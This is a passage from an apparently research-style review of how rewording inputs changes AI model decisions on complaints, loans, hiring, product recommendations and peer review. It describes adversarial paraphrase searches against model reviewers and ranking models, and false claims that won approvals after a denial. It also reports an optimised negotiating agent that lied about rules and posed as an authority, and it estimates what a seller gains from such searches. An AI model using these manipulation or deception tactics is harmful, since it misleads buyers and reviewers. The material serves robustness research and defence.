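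An applicant probably could not cause flips at that rate. The models were small, with about two to eight billion parameters, and often failed to recognise the stronger candidate. Even the best model scored the stronger candidate higher only 78% of the time. The measure also counts a change from a tie to a narrow lead as a flip, and a fifth of the pairs had candidates of the same ability level. Both résumés in a pair changed presentation together, whereas an applicant can change only their own.

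Castleman and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models are more consistent when they are allowed to declare a tie. Each equally qualified pair was two reworded copies of one résumé with different hints about race and gender. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declared a tie in 98% of these pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 was less consistent in other occupations. When a man and a woman with equal qualifications applied to be a wind turbine technician, GPT-5 chose one of them about a third of the time. The choice could reflect the wording, the order or the demographic hints, because all three varied.

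Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, compared 11 models across ten kinds of decision. As a baseline, they changed only punctuation or a single synonym, which flipped about 5% of decisions. Describing the same facts in positive instead of negative terms flipped 5.0% on average, no more than the baseline. The one large exception was investment recommendations (buy, hold or sell), where it flipped 20.4%, compared with 3.7% for loans and 5.6% for insurance claims. Each kind of decision had only about 110 tests.

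The 5% baseline in that study includes run-to-run variation and mistakes in reading the models' answers, so trivial edits caused only part of it. Changing an applicant's name flipped 2.2% of decisions, fewer than the supposedly trivial edits did. The baseline cases may have been closer calls, or the baseline estimate may be too high. The investment result is easier to interpret because it is about four times the baseline and the facts often support more than one reasonable recommendation.

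*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a model justifying opposite loan decisions on the same figures. An applicant requested $73,937 for a vacation. The model rejected the application when it was written in casual language, calling the purpose "a significant red flag". It approved a formal version on the grounds that the applicant's financial strength outweighed that concern. The formal version also called the vacation "much-needed", which arguably adds a claim. The average effects of such changes can be small. In a related test on Gemma 3 12B, the effect of flawless over error-filled English on loan approval was +0.035.

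The clearest evidence against a large wording effect comes from medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three leading models on clinical cases after rewording the phrases that expressed ethical values. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual decision, compared with 3% when the text was identical, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the values expressed in a case changed decisions far more often. The paper concludes that the models respond to values and not to surface wording. That is reasonable for the typical case, but an average below 9% could still include a few very unstable cases, as Priest's complaints did.

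### Applicants who try again

None of these audits lets an applicant read a refusal, rewrite the application and submit it again. Priest's 36 versions come closest, but the rewriting models produced them all without seeing any decisions. A real claimant could use the stated reason for a refusal to focus on the weak point.

In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did test how models respond when customers come back after a refusal. They wrote 130 refund, insurance, banking and university requests that clearly failed written criteria because one required item, such as a receipt, was missing. When a model denied a request, a simulated customer replied in the same conversation. Polite requests to reconsider and emotional appeals succeeded at most 1.9% of the time. A rule determined the answer in these cases, so the margin was presumably large, and the low success rate agrees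 with the concentration that Priest's figures imply.

False claims were much more successful. In all seven combinations of model and reasoning setting in the main comparison, the models approved requests 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the customer falsely claimed to have the missing item in reply to the denial than when the claim came in a fresh request. The stronger model GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests that should have failed. A false claim changes the content of the request, so its success does not count as resampling by rewording. But the difference between the two positions is an effect of presentation, because the claim was word for word the same in both. The effect consistently favored replies to the denial, so a dishonest customer could rely on it without repeated tries.

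Yao and colleagues did not test what happens when a customer sends many fresh rewordings of an honest but borderline request. Resampling should work best in that case, but the audits of complaints, hiring and credit largely did not measure it.

No money changed hands in these experiments either. Priest's complaints were real, but a model only labelled whether each should be paid. The prompt for the GPT models also said that only about 3% of complaints end in payment, and a different figure might have moved more complaints towards or away from the boundary. A bank would normally check its own records before paying, and might send large claims to a member of staff. The labels also cover only whether the customer should receive money, not how much. A flip could be worth five dollars or five thousand, so these rates alone cannot show how much money a favourable wording is worth.

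## Studies that measure wording in money

Researchers express the effect of wording in money by measuring how large a price difference it can offset. Buecheler and colleagues built such a test for AI shopping assistants and used it to measure the monetary value of truthful rewording.

### Putting a price on a sentence

The test starts with two products, such as two pairs of headphones, that have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers add one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose it, and ask the model which product it would recommend. They repeat the question with the product with the added sentence priced 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26% above the other. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the premium at which the model recommends that product half the time. If the model chose that product in 60% of runs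 at a 12% premium and 40% at 18%, a straight line between the two points would give a price-equivalent of 15%.

The researchers used six pairs of products and ran each pair 24 times at each price, with the temperature set to 0.7. The favoured product came first in half of the runs. Each product in a pair carried the sentence half the time, so a preference for one product could not be mistaken for an effect of the sentence.

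Suppose the margin in favour of the product is d − λg, where d is the effect of the sentence, g is the premium in percent, and λ is the margin lost for each point of premium. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the margin is zero and the model is evenly split, which is d/λ. A large value can therefore mean that the sentence has a strong effect or that the model responds weakly to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium. GPT-4o did so 1% of the time, so its price-equivalents are better evidence of the sentence's effect.

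By the same formula, effects of very different sizes can all produce choice rates near 100%. At equal prices, a product with a sentence of d = 5 is chosen 99.3% of the time and one with a sentence of d = 10 is chosen 99.995% of the time, a difference that a few hundred trials could barely detect. If λ is 0.5, the price-equivalents of these sentences are 10% and 20%. In the experiment, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials at equal prices. It chose a product whose extra sentence only mentioned a printed serial number in 99%. The price-equivalents were 12.9% for the customer claim and 2.0% for the serial number.

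Ranking sentences by choice rate can even put them in the wrong order. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of the time at equal prices but was worth only 1.6%. When one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it, the first product won only 72% of the time, but the wording was worth 22.3%. This reversal would be impossible if λ were the same for every sentence. Buecheler and colleagues estimate λ at about 1.1 with no added sentence, 0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim and 0.1 with the keep-or-return wording, so some sentences also seem to make the model less responsive to price.

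### Twelve truthful rewrites

One of their experiments comes close to resampling a description by rewording it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote twelve truthful versions of a full product description that already included the 10,000-customer claim and a low-stock statement. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% for the worst version to 8.0% for the best, and the two versions' 95% intervals did not overlap. On a $130 item, the worst version would let the seller charge about $3.00 more than an otherwise identical rival and the best about $10.40 more, a difference of about $7.40.

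The result comes from one pair of products, and other pairs could give different results. When Buecheler and colleagues tested the 10,000-customer claim on its own, its price-equivalent varied from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs. Some of the spread between rewrites is also sampling noise, because GPT-4o's answers were sampled. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, since the intervals for the highest and lowest estimates don't overlap, but choosing those two from twelve noisy estimates exaggerates the gap.

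The $7.40 is also the difference between the worst and best wordings, which is more than a seller would gain by switching from an ordinary wording to the best one. If the rewrites are spread evenly around the midpoint of 5.15%, the best one is 2.85 percentage points above a typical one, or $3.70 on the $130 item.

Some of that gain may come from persuasion. For example, versions that open with the number of customers might do better for every product. Testing the same patterns on other products would show how much of the spread is chance variation, but nobody has reported such a test.

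The evidence of chance variation is better for the buyer's wording. Buecheler and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its recommendation in four equivalent ways. One phrasing raised the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim from 12.0% to 17.7% but lowered that of the keep-or-return wording from 17.2% to 14.0%. A seller who knew only that the buyer had rephrased its question could not have predicted which claim would benefit.

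### Other levers on the same scale

The table compares the price-equivalents, in percent, of several ways to influence the model's choice of headphones. Zeros include cases where the model avoided the favoured product even at equal prices.

| Lever | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
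| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 in 10 keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 25% of shoppers, against 1 in 4 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| First position | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Customer counts and expert recommendations add information, so a model that gives them weight may be acting sensibly. GPT-4o also seems to respond to their meaning. On a coffee machine, a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one by audio experts only 1.9%. These effects were similar for headphones and coffee machines, so they are not chance variation.

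The keep-or-return wording states the same fact in two ways, but it is still persuasion because it consistently favours one side. On coffee machines, GPT-4o preferred the favourably worded option even when it cost 26% more, the highest premium tested. By Sher and McKenzie's argument, the choice of wording might also give the model information about the product. The wording did not affect the choices of Llama-3.3-70B and Jev.

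Changing only how a number was written had almost no effect on GPT-4o. It treated "25%" and "1 in 4" alike, as it did ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. Jev, however, chose headphones rated 4.8 out of 5 over headphones rated 9.6 out of 10 only 21% of the time when their prices were equal.

When identical products had the same price, every model almost always chose the one listed first, and the platform controls that order. Being listed first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2% on the four price-sensitive models, compared with 14.0% on GPT-4o mini and over 80% on Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which largely ignored price.

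Only the twelve rewrites look much like resampling, and their 5.7-point spread is smaller than the gain from adding a strong claim. Buecheler and colleagues also tried nine claims on each of five pairs of headphones, then retested the best claim for each pair. The chosen claims were worth 13.3 points more than the average of the nine. An expert recommendation won every time, so a seller would hardly need to repeat the search for each product.

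The format of the data can have a larger effect than the rewrites did. Jev usually received the product descriptions as ordinary text. When Jev received the same facts as structured data with named options in an earlier run, the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim was 10.8% instead of 2.0% for headphones, and more than 26% instead of 1.6% for coffee machines. The buyer or platform normally chooses the format, so a seller can benefit from it but can't try different formats to get a better result.

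### Why one effect can have very different prices

Allouah and colleagues measured similar effects in terms of price. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages of eight products and randomized the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's score. If a feature adds b to the score and the logarithm of the price has a coefficient of −a, adding the feature and multiplying the price by e^(b/a) leaves the score unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 and a is 1.623, which gives a multiplier of 2.13, or a 113% higher price.

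| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

These figures are far larger than the 1 to 3% price premium that price-sensitive models accepted for the first-listed of several identical products. Much of the gap probably arises because models respond more to price when nothing else differs and prices are easy to compare. When Allouah and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 eight identical products, one of them 5% cheaper, it failed to choose the cheaper one only 1.3% of the time. Their estimates imply that a 5% price cut on the mixed pages would raise a product's share only from 10% to about 10.8%.

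The value of a rewrite could therefore be much higher where products differ. The estimate of λ for the 10,000-customer claim is 0.3, so an advantage of 2.85 percentage points corresponds to a margin of about 0.86. If the same margin applied to GPT-4.1 on a mixed page, it would offset a price about 70% higher. It may not apply, because wording may matter less when brands, ratings and features also affect the choice. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite descriptions, but they measured the change in market share, not its value in money.

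A buyer's instruction to prioritise price made the models much more price-sensitive and reduced the monetary value of the "Overall Pick" label. The position figures may be too high for models that reason at length, because *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports that position effects at the moment of choice occur mainly at lower reasoning effort.

### Hotel valuations that move with the question

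The dollar value that language models place on a hotel's review score depends on both the model and the prompt. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) ran 28 models at temperature zero on 3,600 choices between New York hotels. At a price of $250 a night, the implied value of one more point on a ten-point review scale ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Changing the prompt format shifted the dollar amounts systematically but kept the models in the same order, so a dollar valuation is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt format.

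Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave three models 240 choices between hotel rooms, also at temperature zero. In the original order, GPT-4o's choices implied that a harbour view was worth 116 Hong Kong dollars (about 15 US dollars). When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms in every choice, the value rose to HK$365 (about US$47). For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while for Gemini-3.1-Pro it barely changed, from HK$264 to HK$241. The values also varied across three paraphrases of the prompt, least for Gemini-3.1-Pro and most for Llama, for which some became negative.

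Part of this movement is estimation error. In the original order, the view had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's choices, so the HK$116 estimate was very uncertain.

The same study found larger changes in value when descriptions gained or lost content. A longer description of the harbour view, which mentioned famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Cutting the details about breakfast and cocktails from the description of the hotel club roughly halved the club's value. These edits change the information or persuasion in a description, and a hotel could expect each one to shift the value in the same direction every time.

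In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the same valuation in two forms. One question asked for the most a user would pay for an item. The other described two priced offers and asked how much the price of offer B would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for room A and $420 for room B, and the rooms cost $250 and $330. The user gains $50 from A and $90 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $40 to make the user indifferent. If the model's answer to the direct comparison is $10, the two results differ by $30.

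Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and found the single set of item values that best fitted each model's average answers. The typical gap between the fitted values and those answers was $8 to $18 for flights, $38 to $142 a month for apartments and $104 to $247 a night for hotels, depending on the model. The hotel figures may be unusually large because the offers included rooms rated half a star at up to $1,000 a night. In 2.1 to 12.5% of comparisons, the two forms of question favoured opposite offers by more than sampling error could explain.

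These gaps remain however many runs are averaged. Ford and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a value from one consistent set, a gap that is fixed for that question, and noise that changes on every run. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of $40, averaging 15 runs leaves an uncertainty of about $10 and averaging 1,500 leaves about $1, but the $30 gap stays the same. A buyer who repeats an identical prompt many times likewise gets a more precise answer, but that answer depends just as much on the prompt.

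Each form of question had only one wording, and the buyer would write both, so this experiment did not test paraphrases. It also assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally. A model that accounted for a tight budget could give unequal answers for a good reason.

### What a seller gains from a search

The twelve rewrites give a rough estimate of what a search is worth. If the price-equivalents of rewrites follow a normal curve, the highest and lowest of twelve draws should be about 3.26 standard deviations apart on average. The spread of 5.7 points therefore implies a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or $2.27 on a $130 item. On average, the best of two draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of twelve is 1.63 above, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above.

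The seller finds the best version by testing each rewrite on a private copy of the buyer's model, with 30 runs at each of eight prices. That takes 240 calls per rewrite, or 24 cents if a call costs a tenth of a cent. The seller then raises the price until the new text wins as often as an ordinary one did before.

| Rewrites tested | Gain per sale | Cost of testing | Net gain, 1 sale | Net gain, 10 sales | Net gain, 1,000 sales |
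|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.28 | $0.48 | $0.80 | $12 | $1,283 |
| 12 | $3.70 | $2.88 | $0.82 | $34 | $3,703 |
| 100 | $5.70 | $24.00 | −$18.30 | $33 | $5,679 |

Testing a hundred rewrites loses money on a single sale. Over ten sales it does slightly worse than testing twelve, but over a thousand it does clearly better. The last row is the least certain, because twelve rewrites are a weak basis for estimating how good the best of a hundred would be.

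Measurement noise would reduce all of these gains. If noise produced half of the variance between the measured price-equivalents, the true gain from the version that tested best would on average be half its measured gain. The gain from twelve rewrites would then be $1.85 per sale, which would still cover the cost of testing by the second sale.

The seller could instead keep the price and win more customers. With a λ of 0.3, a text that is 2.85 percentage points better would win about 70% of the time at a price where an ordinary one wins half the time. That means about 20 more sales for every 100 customers, worth $400 if the seller makes $20 on each. Raising the price would add $185, so keeping it is better whenever the profit per sale is above about $9.

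These calculations assume that the rival doesn't search for better wording. If both sellers search equally hard, neither has an advantage on average, and both pay for the testing. The calculations also assume that the winning text keeps working. The seller may have to search again after an update to the buyer's model, although at $2.88 for twelve rewrites it could afford to do so often. The percentages might not apply to a large contract, because the products in these tests cost at most $300.

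Access to the model is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of calls. A seller without a copy of the model would have to test on real customers, and testing twelve rewrites would take 2,880 offers, nearly three years' worth for a shop with 1,000 customers a year. Testing at one price would cut this to 360 offers, or 30 per rewrite. With so few offers, the measured success rate of a rewrite that truly succeeds 50% of the time would typically be off by about nine percentage points, so the seller could easily pick the wrong version.

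## Experiments that search for a winning wording

A seller who tests several rewrites and keeps the best may have found a lucky text, which is resampling by rewording, or a style that the buyer's model generally favours, which is persuasion. Researchers have run such searches on product listings, scientific papers and bargaining games. Most succeeded, but few researchers did the follow-up tests that would show why.

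### How to separate chance from persuasion

The seller could learn more by resubmitting the winning text to the same model, submitting it to a different model, and using its style for a different offer. The table shows whether the text or style should still beat an ordinary rewording in each test.

| Why the text won | Same model again | Different model | Same style, different offer |
|---|---|---|---|
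| A lucky run | no | no | no |
| Chance variation with wording | yes | no | no |
| Persuasion that works on one model | yes | no | yes |
| Persuasion that works on many models | yes | yes | yes |

A wording can win through a lucky run only if the model's answers vary between runs. If the wording fails on a different model, the result is ambiguous, because some persuasive styles work on only one model. Trying the wording on a different offer is therefore the most informative of the three tests. All three assume that the rewrite states the same facts as the original, since a rewrite with better content would also pass.

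Gains usually shrink in retests rather than vanish. Suppose a text scores 10 points above the original during the search, 7 when the seller retests it on the same model, and 4 on another model. About 3 points then came from lucky runs, 3 depend on the particular model, and 4 are common to both models.

### Product descriptions rewritten for a ranking model

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite product descriptions so that another model would rank the products higher. They matched each shopping request, adapted from a Reddit post, with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 requests, they rewrote one randomly chosen listing and counted how many places it rose or fell. Seven rewriters received the same one-sentence instruction and did not see the request.

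| Rewriter | Average places gained, five ranking models | Worst ranking model | Best ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.57 | −0.20 | +1.12 |
| GPT-5 | +0.56 | +0.13 | +0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 | +0.15 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.26 | −0.26 | +1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.03 | −0.27 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.07 |

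Undirected rewriting therefore does not reliably improve rankings. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites ranked lower than the originals on all five ranking models. Advice about style did not help much either. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 fifteen instructions that were more detailed, such as to sound authoritative or write an advertisement, and eleven did worse on average than the one-sentence instruction.

These averages mostly reflect systematic effects of the rewriting, because chance gains and losses nearly cancel over 2,000 listings. Any chance variation is in the much larger scatter around the averages. Most standard errors are about 0.07 places, so a single listing's result typically differed from the average by about three places (0.07 × √2,000 = 3.1).

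In their first follow-up test, Bagga and colleagues resubmitted identical descriptions for a sample of 200 requests to the same ranking models with different seeds or temperatures. Between 70 and 86% of the variance in rank changes repeated, depending on the pair of models, so random variation between runs explains only a minor part of it.

Differences between listings account for some of the repeatable part. A listing that starts last can only rise, and some original descriptions had more room for improvement than others. Comparing several rewrites of the same listing would separate these differences from the chance effect of wording, but the researchers do not report such a comparison. If the choice of wording accounted for a standard deviation of only one place, the best of ten rewrites would rank about 1.5 places above an average one, which is more than the average gain from any of the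 seven rewriters.

However, that advantage would apply to one request. A shop listing competes for many different requests, and wording that is lucky for one may be unlucky for the next. If the luck were independent across 100 requests, the standard deviation of its average would fall from one place to a tenth of a place, while persuasive wording would keep its average advantage. Chance variation is therefore more useful to a supplier seeking one decision from one buyer than to a shop whose listing competes for thousands of requests.

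The researchers also searched for better instructions to give GPT-4.1. Another copy of the model revised each of the fifteen instructions based on how the resulting descriptions ranked. The researchers then tested the final instructions on new listings and on two ranking models not used in the search. On those two models, 28 of the 30 results improved. This is good evidence that the search found generally useful advice, because a description that ranked well by luck for one listing could not help another.

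The improvement mostly made up for bad starting points. Only 9 of those 30 results put the listings above their original rank. The choice of rewriter mattered more than the search. The best final instruction raised listings by an average of 0.29 places across all five ranking models, about half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 did with the one-sentence instruction.

Some of the gain probably came from changed content. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness. The lowest-scoring rewrites added marketing claims, such as calling a pair of flip-flops comfortable. Bagga and colleagues attribute the gains to better content.

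### Abstracts reworded for a model reviewer

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) comes closer to a search over equivalent wordings. Kaneko changed only the abstracts of papers that five conferences had not accepted, then had a model review each whole paper. An attacking model wrote eight paraphrases in each of 32 rounds and was given the scores of earlier ones. The reviewing model scored every paraphrase eight times, so one search took 2,048 reviews.

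The table gives average scores for four of the conferences. The last column covers five attacking models.

| Conference and scale | Original | Undirected paraphrases | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1 to 6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
| ICML (1 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| ICLR (0 to 10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| AAAI (1 to 8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 to 5.7 |

The undirected baseline used the same number of paraphrases but no scores to guide them, and it gained much less. This could mean that the search gained by using the scores to find what the reviewers liked, not just by trying many paraphrases. However, Kaneko does not specify whether the baseline figures describe the best paraphrase of each abstract or an average one. If they describe an average one, they do not support this explanation, because they do not show how much an undirected search could gain.

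Kaneko checked in two ways whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A program rejected paraphrases that were too different from the original or read unnaturally. Three doctoral students then compared 64 of the winning abstracts with the originals, giving 2 points for the same meaning, 1 for a partly different meaning and 0 for a completely different one. Their average scores were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8. An average of 1.7 implies that 15 to 30% of the abstracts had at least partly changed in meaning. The undirected paraphrases scored about the same, so there is no sign that the search succeeded by selecting altered claims.

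About half of the gain remained with other reviewers. Averaged over the five conferences, the original score was 2.7. The winning abstracts scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with a different one. The average gain was 1.6 points with the same reviewer and 0.8 with a different one. The gain with a different reviewer most likely comes from wording that several models score highly. The other 0.8 points could come from lucky runs, chance variation with wording, or persuasion that works only on the reviewer used in the search. Paraphrasing the winning abstracts again removed part of the gain, which suggests that some of it depended on the exact text.

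The choice of papers may also have inflated the gains. Kaneko used only papers that the model reviewers had scored below half of the maximum. Some of these probably scored low by bad luck, so a new version would tend to score higher whatever its wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, where two models rewrote 120 papers across a wide range of quality. Low scores tended to rise after rewriting, and high scores tended to fall.

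Li and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting every paper in opposite directions. Emphasising the reported results raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Opposite effects like these are good evidence of persuasion. Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler changed the average by less than 0.02 points, though individual scores may have changed more. Combining all six favourable changes raised the score substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did.

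A search may not be necessary. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single rewrite, made without feedback, raised the scores of 60 papers across three reviewing models. A gain on the first try suggests that the rewrites added something the models generally favour. That may not be the wording, because some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

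### Why the best result looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality, even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose a seller tests 100 rewrites 20 times each, and every rewrite has a true win rate of 50%. The top scorer will win about 77% of its tests, but only about 50% when tested again.

In general, let the true effects of n rewrites have a standard deviation of τ, and let the measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal curves, the winner's measured advantage over an average rewrite exceeds its true advantage by

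c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²),

where c is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal curve. It grows with n, so a longer search increases the overstatement along with the true gain. More runs per rewrite reduce σ, and with it the overstatement.

In Kaneko's search, noise could inflate the winning paraphrase's score. If repeated reviews of one paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of eight reviews has a standard error of 0.18, and the highest-scoring of 256 equally good paraphrases would appear about 0.5 points better than it is. The gains were 1.1 to 1.8 points on the five-point ICML scale, so noise of this size could explain a substantial part of them but not all. Kaneko reports averages over three reviewer runs without saying whether these were separate from the scores that picked the winner. Scores from a different reviewer avoid this problem because they did not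 influence the choice.

The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of measurements and evaluate it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for people who search for the best prompt on a benchmark. Its method repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to measure performance. In the paper's experiments, the winner's score from the search could be inflated enough to change which system looked best.

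In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an automated system revised 30 papers in response to a model reviewer. The best revision of each paper gained an average of 1.16 points with that reviewer, but the gain shrank to 0.65 with an independent one. The revisions could include new experiments, so part of the remaining gain was probably real improvement.

### Search compared with simple methods

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a search that uses feedback with a single attempt by the same attacking model. Both added persuasive text to an item's description, and the researchers measured the item's rank in 83 lists of seven to ten items. The search raised items by the equivalent of 1.6 places in a ten-item list, compared with 0.5 for the single attempt. It put 24% of the items first, compared with 7% for the single attempt. The search needed an average of 74 calls to the ranking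 model per item.

A content rewrite made without querying the ranking model gained the equivalent of 1.1 places, and the difference between this and the search's gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The search's extra calls may therefore gain a seller little more than one good rewrite would.

Nimase and colleagues also tested the winning texts on other ranking models. The gain was 1.6 places on Llama-3.1-8B (the model used in the search), 1.4 on Qwen2.5-14B and 1.7 on Mistral-7B, but only 0.9 on GPT-4o-mini. The texts succeeded mostly through persuasion that works on several models, but they added claims instead of restating the original ones.

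Another of their tests changed the ranking prompt and the evaluation procedure but kept the texts and the model the same. The gain from one method, which searches for effective strings of tokens, fell to a fifth of its previous size. The fall may be unusually large because the old procedure had used the wrong prompt format for the model. Even so, it is further evidence that a seller's private copy must match the buyer's whole prompt.

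A search that rewards only profit may change the facts presented as well as the wording. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) optimised a GPT-5.2 opponent to earn as much as possible in four economic games against six other AI agents. In the bargaining game, two players divided 100 units and each had costs of 30, so any deal left 40 units of profit to share. The opponent earned 20 to 22 units before the search and 39 to 65 after it. When the opponent earned more than 40, the other agent lost money on a deal it could have refused without losing anything.

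Wang and colleagues measured these gains in 20 new games per agent, so picking the best of many noisy results does not explain them. The opponent often succeeded by lying about the rules or pretending to be an authority. Because these tactics change the content of the offer, the experiment doesn't measure the value of choosing among equivalent wordings. It does suggest that a profit-seeking adversary may gain more from deception than from honest rewording, and that a buyer should expect both.

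### Evidence from each follow-up test

| Study | Same model again | Different model | Different offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagga and colleagues | 70 to 86% of the variance repeated | Improved instructions helped on two new models | Improved instructions helped on new listings |
| Kaneko | Not reported separately | About half of the gain remained | Not tested |
| Nimase and colleagues | Reranked in ten item orders; the search used two | 55% to all of the gain remained | Not tested |
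| Wang and colleagues | Gains held in new games | Not tested | Not tested |

No study ran all three tests on one set of winning texts. The evidence for persuasion is fairly strong, since gains often carried over to new models and, in *E-GEO*, to new listings. The evidence on chance variation is much weaker. Showing it would require a text that keeps winning on one model but whose style doesn't help other offers, and none of these studies looked for one. They could have missed a large effect, because most guided the search towards wording that already scored well. A better experiment would sample many undirected rewrites of a single offer, check that the facts match, pick the best, and run all three tests on it.

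### Live systems

All of these experiments used simulations or models that the researchers could query freely. An author who submits a paper to a conference can't get 2,048 reviews of it, and would have to search for a winning wording with a private reviewer model. The author could then expect a result closer to Kaneko's 0.8 points than to his 1.6, unless the conference used the same model.

Kaneko notes that AAAI and ICLR have run trials of model-based tools to support peer review. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) simulated authors revising 984 papers over ten rounds of model reviews. Scores rose for 36% of the papers in some scenarios. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so the result does not show what would happen with a conference's own system.

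Human decisions also vary, so a live system should be compared with human consistency rather than perfect consistency. Hatzel and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers. A paper that one committee rejected had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. Authors could in principle exploit that variation by resubmitting, but each try takes months.

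Nimase and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which text found by a search on product rankings also worked on commercial search engines in production. The result shows that this transfer is possible, but not how often sellers attempt it or how much they earn. Bagga and colleagues left out personalisation, paid placement and changes in price and stock, and they let only one seller rewrite at a time.

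There is also little public evidence on how many tries a live system allows. A platform could limit how often a seller edits a listing, and a buyer could log every version of an offer and notice that the facts never change. Rivals can read public product descriptions and copy a persuasive style, which would erode the first seller's advantage. Wording that won by chance is harder to copy usefully, because it would probably not help a different product.

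## Tests of ways to make decisions less dependent on wording

A remedy can be judged by how many of the seller's extra draws it removes. Fixing the seed removes none, because each version of an offer then gets the same answer every time, but the seller can still choose which version to send. The buyer has to make different versions of the same offer lead to the same decision, or stop the seller from benefiting from trying different versions.

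### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Priest tested whether rewriting complaints in a standard style makes decisions more consistent. The test used 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version in plain, neutral, polite English with events in chronological order, then chose a remedy for each rewritten text. In a further test, it also rewrote every version in formal business English and in simple everyday English, and Priest combined the three decisions.

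Priest measured instability by scoring each remedy 0 (no action), 1 (a non-monetary correction) or 2 (a payment) and averaging the difference in scores between two versions of the same complaint. It measured the gaps between groups on the same scale.

| GPT-4o-mini's decisions | As written | One plain style | Three styles combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between college and high-school styles | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
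| Gap between high-status and low-status styles | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Average difference between two versions | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| Chance that two versions differ on payment | 4.1% | not reported | 3.6% |

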